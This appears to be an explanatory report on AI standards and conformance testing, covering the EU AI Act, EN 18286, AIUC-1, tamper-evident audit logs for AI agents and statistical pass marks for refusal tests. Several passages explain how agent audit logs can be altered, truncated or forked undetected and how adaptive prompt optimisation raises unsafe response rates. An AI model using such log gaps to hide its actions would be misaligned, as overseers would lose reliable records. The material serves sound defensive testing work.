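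EN 18286 is a European standard for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, reproduces the contents list of an October 2025 draft, which includes clauses on verification and validation, data management, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A requirement to have a validation procedure is a requirement on the provider's process, not on the product. An auditor can confirm that the provider validated its system under its own procedure, but the system may still be poor if the procedure was undemanding.

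### Documents that mix tests and process checks

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from a consortium whose members include Salesforce and JP Morgan. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author has joined the consortium, describes more than 50 safeguards in six domains, with quarterly third-party tests and annual certification. The newsletter contrasts AIUC-1's "testable, requirement-level controls" with the principles in NIST's framework and the management requirements in ISO/IEC 42001. The contrast is fair overall, but the AIUC-1 requirements it describes belong to all four groups.

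One requirement is to prevent one customer's data from reaching another customer. A tester can plant an invented record in the first customer's account and question the second customer's agent about it, and a single leak is a failure. The requirement to restrict unsafe tool calls needs a list of unsafe calls. The requirement to prevent hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, needs a set of questions and a tolerable error rate, because read literally, it would fail a product for one invented citation.

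AIUC-1 also requires third-party testing of tool calls. This is a process requirement, though it looks like the most testable item. An auditor can check it by reading the test report, and a product with terrible results would satisfy it unless another requirement sets a pass mark. The requirement that a designated person approve certain system changes also needs an audit.

The requirement to prevent catastrophic misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats cannot be tested as a whole. Testers can check whether an agent refuses particular requests, but no experiment can show that the safeguards would prevent an attack. Resilient Cyber, though otherwise enthusiastic, calls this domain one of the more aspirational and the separate safety domain "incredibly opaque and subjective".

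Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework the government launched in 2022, separates the two kinds of check. Technical tests run the model to measure properties such as fairness and robustness, while process checks require documentary evidence of how the company governs it. AI Verify does not set ethical standards for the company to pass. A company can therefore publish its results and say it used AI Verify to get them, but calling itself "AI Verify compliant" would wrongly suggest that it had met such a standard.

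### Presumption of conformity

In EU law, meeting a standard can also shift the burden of proof. The AI Act sets fairly general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A harmonised standard is a European standard, requested by the European Commission, that translates such requirements into technical ones. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, a provider that meets it gets a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, public authorities then have to disprove conformity.

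The presumption of conformity applies only if the provider actually meets the standard, and it is not evidence about the product. A provider that relies on it is therefore claiming to meet the standard, and needs the same support for that claim as anyone else. The European Commission wrote in a February 2026 letter that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant", but its own explanation of the burden of proof does not support a statement that strong.

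The same letter describes how these standards are made. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations, in this case CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI drafts the standards. Commission officials attend as observers but do not take part in the drafting. When a standard is finished, the Commission assesses whether it satisfies the request and the law, then decides whether to cite it. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

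### The European standards in late 2026

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission made the request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

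EN 18286 was the first standard to arrive. According to Digital Policy Alert, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after its citation in the Official Journal. The other requested standards were still in development that October. EN 18286 has a narrower effect than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it announces that the standard "changes everything". Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's update from 2 December, specifies that the presumption of conformity covers Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. A provider that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption for its system's accuracy or robustness, or for the record-keeping that Article 12 requires.

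The first harmonised standard for the AI Act thus lets a provider gain a legal presumption of conformity without anybody testing an AI system against a common pass mark. This is reasonable for Article 17, which covers the provider's processes, but the claim "conforms to the harmonised standard for the AI Act" on a product page would badly mislead a customer.

The missing standards also helped to delay the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main obligations for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and law enforcement. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act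 After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. If the standards are late again, providers will have to show compliance with the law itself, without a presumption of conformity.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have a code of practice instead. The Commission has endorsed the code as a voluntary way of showing compliance, but the preamble to the Omnibus confirms that such codes do not grant a presumption of conformity. The AI Act would allow a presumption for general-purpose models that met a harmonised standard, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested such a standard by October 2026. A developer can claim that it follows the code, but should not describe this as conformity with a harmonised standard.

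### Fixed and flexible thresholds

Most of the unfinished standards concern the AI system itself, so they could in principle contain testable requirements. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, recommends that the standards focus on risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Existing international standards tend to focus instead on the objectives of the organisation using AI. The brief, which presents its authors' views and not an official position, also recommends that the standards cover products across their whole life and state clear, verifiable requirements. It says that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity.

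They then concede that horizontal standards, which apply across sectors, may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or to fully define how to measure accuracy. They make similar concessions about robustness measurements, human oversight and the exact events that a system should log. For accuracy, they propose general requirements to ensure that providers select metrics and thresholds that are demonstrably appropriate. This splits the accuracy requirement between an assessor, who judges whether the provider chose a suitable threshold, and a tester, who checks whether the system meets it.

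The case for fixed thresholds is that they make claims checkable and comparable. Suppose two companies sell software for screening job applicants, and both claim to meet the accuracy standard. If one chose a threshold of 95% and the other chose 80%, each on its own data, the shared claim does little to help a customer choose between them. A provider that sets its own threshold can also wait for the test results before choosing it. Fixed thresholds save work too, particularly for small companies that would otherwise have to justify their choices to an assessor.

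The case for flexibility is that one number rarely suits different uses. If a disease affects one patient in a hundred, a system that declares everybody healthy is 99% accurate but detects no cases. A hospital would care far more about the proportion of sick patients the system finds, whereas a company screening applicants might care about differences in error rates between groups. Numbers also go out of date. Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) puts the average time to develop a European standard at around six years, so a threshold that seemed ambitious at the start could be trivial by publication.

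The JRC brief is probably right that a single accuracy threshold for all high-risk systems would be a mistake. The case against thresholds is weaker for narrow uses, and the brief mentions standards being developed for particular types of system, such as computer vision. The case is weaker still for logging, where the brief suggests that a standard could require a minimum set of items such as timestamps and software versions. If a standard lets the provider choose the metric and threshold, the provider should fix both before testing and publish them with the claim, so that customers can at least see how demanding the threshold was.

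### Whether the criteria are public

To repeat a check, an outsider needs the text of the requirement, the test method, the pass mark and access to the product. AARM's text is free to read and reuse. EN 18286 is for sale, so a customer or journalist has to pay to find out what a provider has claimed. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would make certain standards referenced in EU law freely accessible. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to consider it.

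People also disagree about how open the drafting should be. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes. According to the Commission's letter, its staff had told the group that they held no documents showing those affiliations. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Anyone can test a product against the published standard without seeing the minutes, but keeping them secret makes it harder to learn why a committee left a threshold out.

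A company's own standards can be much harder for outsiders to test. Suppose an AI developer announces that it has shelved a model because the model fell short of the company's safety standards. A model can clearly fail this check, but outsiders may be unable to repeat it. They would need the developer's tests and pass marks, as well as access to the unreleased model.

If a company announces that its model failed to meet its own standards, the claim is fairly believable even without published tests and pass marks, because the announcement goes against the company's commercial interest. But if the company later announced that its next model had met those standards, customers could not check the claim unless the company published the tests and the pass marks.

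## Turning requirements into tests

A requirement that two readers would test in the same way is still only a sentence. Turning it into tests takes five steps:

1. Split the requirement into test assertions.
2. Write inputs for each assertion, including some with a known defect.
3. Fix the expected result for each input.
4. Label each test with the clause it checks.
5. List the requirements that have no test.

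One example of a requirement is "Every audit record contains a hash of the previous record, and the chain can be verified offline." It closely follows one in *AGT Conformance*, Microsoft's guide to a conformance suite for its Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT), software that checks AI agents' actions against a policy and logs them. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that links records in the same way. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

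### Splitting the requirement

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the fingerprint. When each record contains the hash of the one before it, anyone who edits an old record creates a mismatch with the hash stored in the next one.

The requirement covers two programs. The platform writes the hashes and a verifier checks them, so either could be wrong while the other works. The sentence yields four assertions:

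- Every record after the first has a field for the previous record's hash.
- The value in that field is the correct hash of the previous record.
- The verifier accepts an intact chain when it has only the log and no network connection.
- Under the same conditions, the verifier rejects a chain with a wrong or missing link.

Nobody can test the second assertion until the standard defines "the correct hash". Two programs that write a record's fields in different orders will get different hashes for the same record. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* settles this by naming nine fields. The program writes them in alphabetical order without extra spaces, then applies SHA-256, a widely used hash function. The first record has no predecessor, so it stores an empty string instead of a hash.

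The test writer also has to choose which field to alter in an invalid record, and this choice exposes a gap in Microsoft's specification. The nine hashed fields do not include the policy engine's decision. Somebody could change "deny" to "allow" in an old record and every hash would still match, even though the specification requires any modification of an old record to be detectable. Microsoft warns that the hash does not yet cover five newer optional fields and plans to include them in version 1.1, but the decision field is not one of the five. A suite that altered only the "action" field would miss the problem.

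### Valid and invalid inputs

The easiest way to write an invalid input is to copy a valid one and change one thing. IETF's *AID-1-TEST* (2026), a draft set of tests for identity and delegation records, uses this method. The test program applies a specified change to a valid input, runs the verifier and compares its decision with the expected one. Because everything else in the input is valid, a rejection has only one likely cause.

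For the hash chain, suppose a scripted agent makes five tool calls and the platform writes five records. In Microsoft's design, each record stores its own hash and a link, which is a copy of the previous record's hash. The verifier recomputes each record's hash from its contents and compares it with the stored hash (the content check). It also compares each link with the previous record's stored hash (the link check).

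| Log given to the verifier | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intact log | Accept | Every hash and link matches |
| Record 3 altered | Reject | Record 3 does not match its own stored hash |
| Record 3 altered and its stored hash updated | Reject | Record 4 still holds the old hash of record 3 |
| Record 3 deleted | Reject | Record 4 holds a hash that does not belong to record 2 |
| Records 3 and 4 swapped | Reject | Record 4 now follows record 2 but holds the hash of record 3 |

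The suite needs two versions of the altered record, one with the original stored hash and one with the hash updated, as a competent forger would do. If the suite had only the first version, a verifier that ignored the links between records would pass, even though the requirement is about those links.

The suite also needs more than one valid log, including one whose expired records have been deleted. Microsoft's specification requires the platform to delete expired records, by default after 90 days, without breaking the chain. However, the verification procedure recomputes every record's hash from its contents, which is impossible once the contents are gone. The test writer will have to ask Microsoft what the verifier should do with such a log.

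The test writer should derive the expected results from the standard before the first run. If the writer copies the hashes from the platform's own output, a platform that hashes the wrong fields will pass. Computing them with a separate program avoids this. The expected result should also name the record where verification fails. Otherwise, a verifier that misreads a timestamp could reject the log with the deleted record and pass without detecting the deletion.

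### Records missing from the end

Deleting record 5, unlike deleting record 3, leaves a log that still passes every check. Let the hash of record *i* be *h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), where *r*ᵢ is the rest of the record's contents and *H* is the hash function. The checks on record *i* use only that record and the one before it. If all five records pass, the first four therefore pass on their own, and nothing in them indicates that a fifth existed. According to *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening for AI agents, the same is true wherever the log stops, so a log with its end cut off looks just like a complete, shorter log.

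In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain on a log of 10,000 records. They tampered with the log at ten positions, eight spread through the interior and two at the very end. The chain alone detected every swap, but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. Both misses were at the final record, so the chain would have scored 100% if they had tested only interior positions. Also storing a summary of the hashes in each batch of 100 records allowed them to detect the missed changes. However, they warn that if an attacker takes over the machine and cuts off the end of the log, detecting this requires a copy held elsewhere.

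The usual remedy is to give the latest hash to somebody outside the operator's control, such as a customer. The suite can then include a log with record 5 missing, along with the saved hash of record 5, and require the verifier to reject the log. The saved hash also makes it possible to detect a forger who alters record 3 and recomputes every later hash, and it helps against an operator who shows two customers different versions of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that the chain alone detected none of ten such forks, while comparison with hashes saved on a public blockchain detected all ten. Records written since the last save remain unprotected, so the standard has to specify how often the platform saves a hash.

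Microsoft's design decision record, *Merkle Chain for Audit Tamper Evidence*, states that the chain cannot detect its own complete replacement without an outside anchor. But it lists deletion as a change the chain detects, with no exception for the last record. The procedure in Microsoft's specification runs only the content and link checks, so it would accept the log with record 5 missing. The current toolkit does not save hashes externally.

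A test for missing records should be paired with one that uses an intact log. TYPO3's *Audit chain tip anchor*, a design record from a web publishing system, describes an earlier check that stored a count to detect missing records. That check reported truncation on an intact log whenever the system added a record during verification. The developers replaced the count with a signed statement that a particular record still exists and still has the same hash. A suite should therefore include an intact log that grows while the verifier is running, with "accept" as the expected result.

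The original requirement does not mention any of this. The drafters can add a requirement to save the latest hash elsewhere, and the suite can then test it. If they don't, the vendor's claim cannot cover records missing from the end of the log.

### Tracing tests to clauses

A table that matches tests to clauses is useful for more than tracing failures, because it also shows which requirements have no test. For standard X, part of the table might look like this:

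| Requirement | Tests | Reason if there is no test |
|---|---|---|
| Each record contains the previous record's hash, and the chain can be verified offline | The five logs above | |
| The latest hash is held outside the platform | Record 5 missing; intact log that grows during verification | |
| The platform records every action | Five scripted tool calls, five records expected | |
| Deleting expired records does not break the chain | None | The standard does not settle the expected result |
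| The company reviews its logs every month | None | An auditor has to check this |

The hash-chain tests do not cover the requirement to record every action, because a chain protects only the records that somebody put in it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a company's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's log shows three, yet the log still verifies. The paper also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who left real events out of a log kept by an agent's own software and inserted false ones. A hash chain over that log flagged none of 28 such changes, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. A test of completeness needs a count from an independent source, which is why the agent in the example follows a script.

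The list of untested requirements should be public. If a vendor reports that its product passed all 200 tests in a suite, customers can easily assume that the tests covered the whole standard.

### Testing the tests

A suite's tests can themselves be wrong. *Agent Accountability Conformance* (Mih, 2026) proposes several ways to check them. It is another Internet-Draft, which Mih submitted as an individual in July 2026, so the IETF has not endorsed it. Several parts are still missing, but the rules for writing tests are fairly complete.

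Mih requires every suite to contain positive tests, whose inputs the verifier must accept, and must-fail tests, whose inputs it must refuse. To refuse an input, the verifier must report a defect and produce no result, whereas a mismatch is a result that differs from the expected one. Mih argues that a suite that checks only for mismatches would pass a verifier that never refuses anything. For example, a tester might alter record 3 of a log and check only that the verifier returns a different final hash. The verifier would pass this test even if it accepted the altered log.

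Mih's worked example uses two records, one giving an agent permission to act and one describing what the agent did. In the valid pair, the permission record contains the verdict "granted" and the action record cites that record's hash. In what Mih calls a negative test, the action record cites the hash of a different permission record, and the verifier should return a result other than "accept" and give the wrong hash as the reason. In the must-fail test, the verdict is "approved", which is not on the list of recognised verdicts. The verifier must refuse the record rather than treat "approved" as equivalent to "granted".

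Mih's use of "must-fail" is narrower than usual, since a wrong hash is also a known defect that the product has to reject. But the distinction is useful when setting expected results. A verifier can finish checking a log with a deleted record and return "invalid". If a record has no hash field, the verifier should refuse the log. A verifier that skipped the record and accepted the rest would fail the test.

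To find out whether a must-fail test works, Mih removes the defect and runs the test again. Replacing "approved" with "granted" should make the verifier accept the records. If it still rejects them, something else is wrong with the input, and the original rejection did not show that the verifier catches the defect. The same technique works on the hash chain. Suppose the test writer saved the log in a format that changed every hash. The verifier would reject the log with record 3 deleted, but it would also reject the log with record 3 restored. Under Mih's rules, a suite cannot count a category of must-fail tests until it includes a check like this.

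Test writers can also test the suite itself by switching off the verifier's checks one at a time. Without the link check, the verifier should wrongly accept the log with a deleted record, the log with swapped records and the log whose altered record has an updated hash. Without the content check, it should wrongly accept the log whose record was altered without updating the hash. If no test fails when a check is off, the suite does not test that check.

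Mih allows AI models to suggest test cases, but the expected results must come from applying the standard's fixed rules, not from the model. This is a sensible precaution, although a bug in the program that applies the rules would make some expected results wrong. A second, independently written program can expose such bugs. Mih reports a trial in which two independently written programs agreed on fewer than half of a shared set of tests. Declared rules explained most of the differences, and the rest came from a precondition that neither side had stated.

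### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's suite has nine test files, one for each of nine specifications, and three cumulative conformance levels. Baseline covers the specifications for policy and auditing. Standard adds four more, including coverage of agents' identities, and Advanced adds the last three, including one on isolating agents while they run. The guide lists 17 requirements across the three levels and gives a clause for each. Every test has a section number in its name, so a developer can find the relevant part of the specification when a test fails.

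The hash-chain test shows how this labelling can go wrong. Its label refers to section 3 of the audit specification, which contains only a general rule that hash links must make tampering evident. The detailed rules are in section 9, and the method for computing the hash is in section 4. The levels do not match either. The suite requires the chain at Baseline, its lowest level, but the audit specification lists the chain only under the highest of its three levels. A product could therefore meet Level 1 of the specification and fail Baseline.

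Microsoft wrote the specifications, the suite and reference implementations in five programming languages. The same team can therefore correct an ambiguous clause, its test and the code together, and other developers get working examples from the start.

But one mistake can spread to the specification, the code and the tests. Microsoft's specification leaves the policy decision out of the hash, so code that follows it will too. A test writer who works from the list of nine fields has no reason to alter the decision. A pass mainly shows that Microsoft's code agrees with Microsoft's own reading of the specification. The Air Force's COBOL suite was better evidence in this respect because its designers worked from a public standard and tested other companies' compilers.

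An organisation in this position must also apply its rules to itself. Microsoft asks other implementers to show that they pass every test for their level, but it lists its own .NET version at Standard with tests from only two of the six specifications that Standard covers. The audit specification is not one of the two. The .NET version may have passed the other tests, but readers cannot tell from the list.

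The conformant implementations also include products from four outside organisations. If these organisations built their products from the specifications alone, they would be a useful check on the suite, because each disputed failure would reveal a bug or an ambiguous clause.

### A written rule that nobody tested

A suite can look thorough and still miss a rule that its authors wrote down. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (Kong and Cao, 2026) presents a system in which an AI model rates how much a web page repeats itself and cites parts of the page as evidence. A release gate withholds the ratings from publication if any of its checks fails. Among other things, it checks that at least 90% of the citations are accurate, that the ratings rise when the researchers add repetition to a page, and that the model gives the same answer when asked again.

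Kong and Cao tested the gate on 32 sets of prepared outputs, with 21 outputs in each set. Sixteen sets were valid, and the other 16 had faults such as text that broke off early, ratings in reverse order or citations of elements that did not exist. The gate released every valid set and withheld every invalid one. A gate that checked only the format of the outputs released 12 of the invalid sets, so catching the faults in those sets required more than a format check.

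An audit then found that the gate did not check the written requirement for two to four pieces of evidence in every output. The gate calculated citation accuracy across the whole set, so an output with no citations did not lower the score. Kong and Cao prepared eight more valid sets and eight invalid ones that broke only this requirement. The gate released all eight invalid sets. After the researchers added the missing check, it released the eight valid sets and none of the invalid ones.

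A list of the requirements that had no tests would have revealed this gap before the first run. The perfect score on the original 32 sets covered only the faults that Kong and Cao had thought of. As they acknowledge, the later result has the same limit, because they designed the later sets after finding the gap.

The citation checker inside the gate also correctly classified all 504 citations prepared to test it, half of which were invalid, whereas an older version got half of them wrong. But when Kong and Cao ran a small Qwen model under the same citation rules, the checker accepted none of the model's 358 pieces of evidence. Some of these rejections may be due to the strict rules, which required a text citation to match an element's full visible text and a region to overlap the element almost exactly.

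The perfect score is for the checker. The model whose evidence it checked scored zero, and the gate correctly withheld that model's ratings. If a vendor cited the 504 correct classifications to advertise such a system, customers would probably conclude that its website audits were accurate, though the tests showed only that one component followed its specification. Similarly, a hash-chain verifier can pass every test on a platform whose log of the agents' actions is wrong.

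## Setting pass marks for systems whose outputs vary

A hash-chain verifier gives the same result every time it checks the same log, so running each test once is enough, but a language model can refuse a harmful request and then answer the identical request the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting for how random the output is). A grading model classed each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one verdict across the 20 runs.

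Even with the temperature set to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, between 5% and 12% of prompts still changed verdict across five runs, though some of those changes came from the grader. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that outputs vary even at this setting, for example because of how hosting companies batch requests.

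For one of Larsen's models, a single response agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. A single response is therefore unreliable evidence about any particular prompt, but one response to each of many prompts can be good evidence of how often the model fails across the whole set. Requirements should specify that failure rate.

### From a prohibition to a failure rate

Read literally, the requirement "The agent shall not give dangerous advice" fails if even one answer in ten million is bad, so no test could show that an agent meets it. A testable version would be: "When the agent answers prompts drawn at random from set S, fewer than 1% of its responses shall contain dangerous advice, as Annex B defines it. Testers shall show this with 95% confidence." This requirement is weaker than the original, so the vendor's claim has to be weaker too.

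The wording of a pass mark has to make clear what testers are counting. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Readers can work out that about 1.2% of the prompts led to harmful behaviour, but not what share of the responses were harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

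It also has to specify whether set S is the whole subject of the claim or a sample of something larger. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An estimate of the second needs a wider interval, because a different sample of questions might have given a different score. A clear difference between two models on the fixed benchmark can therefore be unclear on the wider population. Customers usually care about the wider population, because their own questions will differ from the benchmark's.

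### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is *p* and testers run *n* independent trials. Each trial is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the testers see no failures, they can rule out any rate that would have made a clean run very unlikely. At 95% confidence, "very unlikely" means a probability below 5%. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

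(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10 |

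The last column assumes that every use resembles the test prompts. If only one use in a thousand is a request for risky advice, a 0.1% failure rate on such requests means about one failure a day instead of 1,000. A standards committee needs to estimate how common these requests are before it can decide whether a failure rate of 1% or 0.1% is tolerable.

"95% confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would complete 299 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this agent's failure rate is below 1%. That probability also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

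The choice of 95% is arbitrary, and Kaur suggests basing the standard of evidence on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator might think that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and start with even odds that the model is unsafe. It would then want a run of trials without failures to shift those odds toward "safe" by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "safe" means 0.5%, that takes 915 trials.

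Requiring a perfect run can reject good products. An agent that fails only 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the 1% limit, would still fail at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. The plan could instead allow one failure in 473 trials. This gives the same 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and the good agent would pass about 92% of the time.

For very rare failures, the number of trials needed becomes impractical. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that an unsafe output with a probability of one in a million will normally not appear within a reasonable testing budget. Ruling out that rate would take about three million trials with no unsafe output. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, so even a perfect score on it cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.14%. Kaur argues that when the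 harm is rare enough, evaluators should look for another kind of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

### Retries

All these calculations assume that the vendor ran the test once. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 trials without a failure. If the vendor runs the test five times, the chance of at least one clean run is about 90% (1 − (1 − 0.37)⁵). A vendor that published only the clean run would seem to have good evidence, although the five runs together would typically contain about five failures in 500 trials.

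This does not require dishonesty. After a bad run, an engineer may decide that the system instructions were badly worded or the grader was too strict, change them and start again. Each change gives the product another chance to pass. Retesting is reasonable if the engineer has fixed the product, but a fix can work only on the prompts that failed, and running the same prompts again would not reveal this.

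The first remedy is to write a plan before testing starts. It should fix the product version, the prompts, the number of trials, the grader, the pass rule and the permitted reasons for discarding a run, such as a server failure. NAAIMES considers this best practice and also asks evaluators to agree on draft reports of the results before they start work on the model. Its guidance mainly concerns capability tests and leaves out refusal tests, but the same precautions make sense for both.

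The vendor should also report every run. NAAIMES recommends labelling logs to show whether a run was for debugging, development or the final result. An outsider who can see the logs can then count the "final" runs.

Fresh test items expose fixes that work only on familiar prompts. NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items to tune the test set-up and keeping the rest for the final run. A suite with 1,000 prompts would then have 200 to 300 left, barely enough to rule out a 1% failure rate even if the product makes no mistakes. A suite author with a pass mark in mind should therefore start from the number of final trials it requires and work back to the size of the suite.

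Some organisations keep the final test items secret. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 public practice prompts per language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. In 2026 NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

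MLCommons also guards against selective reporting. Under its terms, a company that cites AILuminate results by name may cite only official results published on the MLCommons website, so it cannot advertise the best of several private runs. Selective reporting is still possible, because providers can ask MLCommons to omit their results. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems whose providers either did so or prohibited benchmarking, including a preview of xAI's Grok 3.

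### Related prompts, unfamiliar inputs and attackers

The zero-failure bound applies to independent trials, but test prompts are often related. Authors write many of them from templates, so a model that handles one correctly will probably handle others from the same template correctly too. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average size of a family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A run of 299 such prompts with no failures is then equivalent to about 88 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to more than 3%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends reporting a bound from a statistical model of the dependence.

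Repeating prompts has the same drawback. Sending each of 30 prompts ten times produces 300 responses, but if the model always treats a given prompt the same way, those responses count as only 30 trials and the upper limit is 9.5%. Repetition is useful for finding prompts that fail occasionally, but it can't replace a wider range of prompts.

A more basic problem is that the test prompts may not resemble real use. An agent that gives dangerous advice only in Welsh will pass any number of trials in English. Passing every test therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless somebody can show that the test prompts resemble what users send. This is true even if the model cannot tell a test from real use. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they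 resembled the real queries. This is limited evidence against the benchmarks, because they are meant to imitate people with bad intentions and the queries came from ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow the more relevant comparison.

Attackers try a prompt, look at the response and adjust. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced MLCommons' benchmark, describes a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval in which optimising a prompt raised its effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The paper acknowledges that an expert attacking a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses than the benchmark measures.

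A standard meant to cover attackers who adapt to the system's responses could set a requirement for whole attacks, for example that a skilled team working for a week should fail to get the agent to leak customer data. Each team's attempt then counts as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, Kaur counts them as a single trial.

Like a pass in any suite, a failed attack is stronger evidence of safety if unsafe agents rarely survive such attacks and safe agents usually do. If a team would break 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by nine. If the team would instead break 85% of safe agents, it multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Testers can estimate the success rate against unsafe agents by having the team attack a model known to have the weakness, which is the same idea as a must-fail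 test. According to Kaur, AI laboratories often build such models but almost never report the results.

### Correcting for grader error

Few vendors can pay experts to read 3,000 responses for every new version, so they often use another language model as the grader. It will miss some failures and flag some acceptable responses. Let *c* be the share of real failures that the grader catches and *f* the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is *p*, the grader will on average report a rate of

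*m* = *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies to AI graders:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Suppose the grader flags 50 of 1,000 responses, so *m* is 5%. To find *c* and *f*, people have to label some responses and compare their labels with the grader's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4 on a different task, deciding whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the 94 other pairs as similar. With the same rates, our grader would have *c* = 0.871 and *f* = 0.032, and the corrected failure rate would be (0.050 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032), or about 2%. Roughly 31 of the 50 flags would be false alarms.

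This estimate is very uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that allows for errors in *c* and *f* as well as in *m*. Here the 95% interval runs from zero to about 6%, so neither the vendor nor a critic can say whether the failure rate is below 1%.

The interval is wide mostly because the false-alarm rate is based on only 94 human labels. With 940 labels and the same proportion of false alarms, the interval would run from about 0.1% to 4.4%. More trials would narrow it much less, so a vendor in this position should spend its money on human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot, perhaps ten acceptable responses and ten failures, to decide which kind needs more labels.

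Correcting a measured rate for grader error can give impossible results when there are too few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check whether products recommended by language models appeared in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, one of the grader's two error rates was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The grader was also wrong about 2% of the time on films but 22% on Amazon products, so a vendor should measure its grader's errors on the kind of responses it will grade. The human labels may also have been biased, because the labelling form showed people the grader's verdict.

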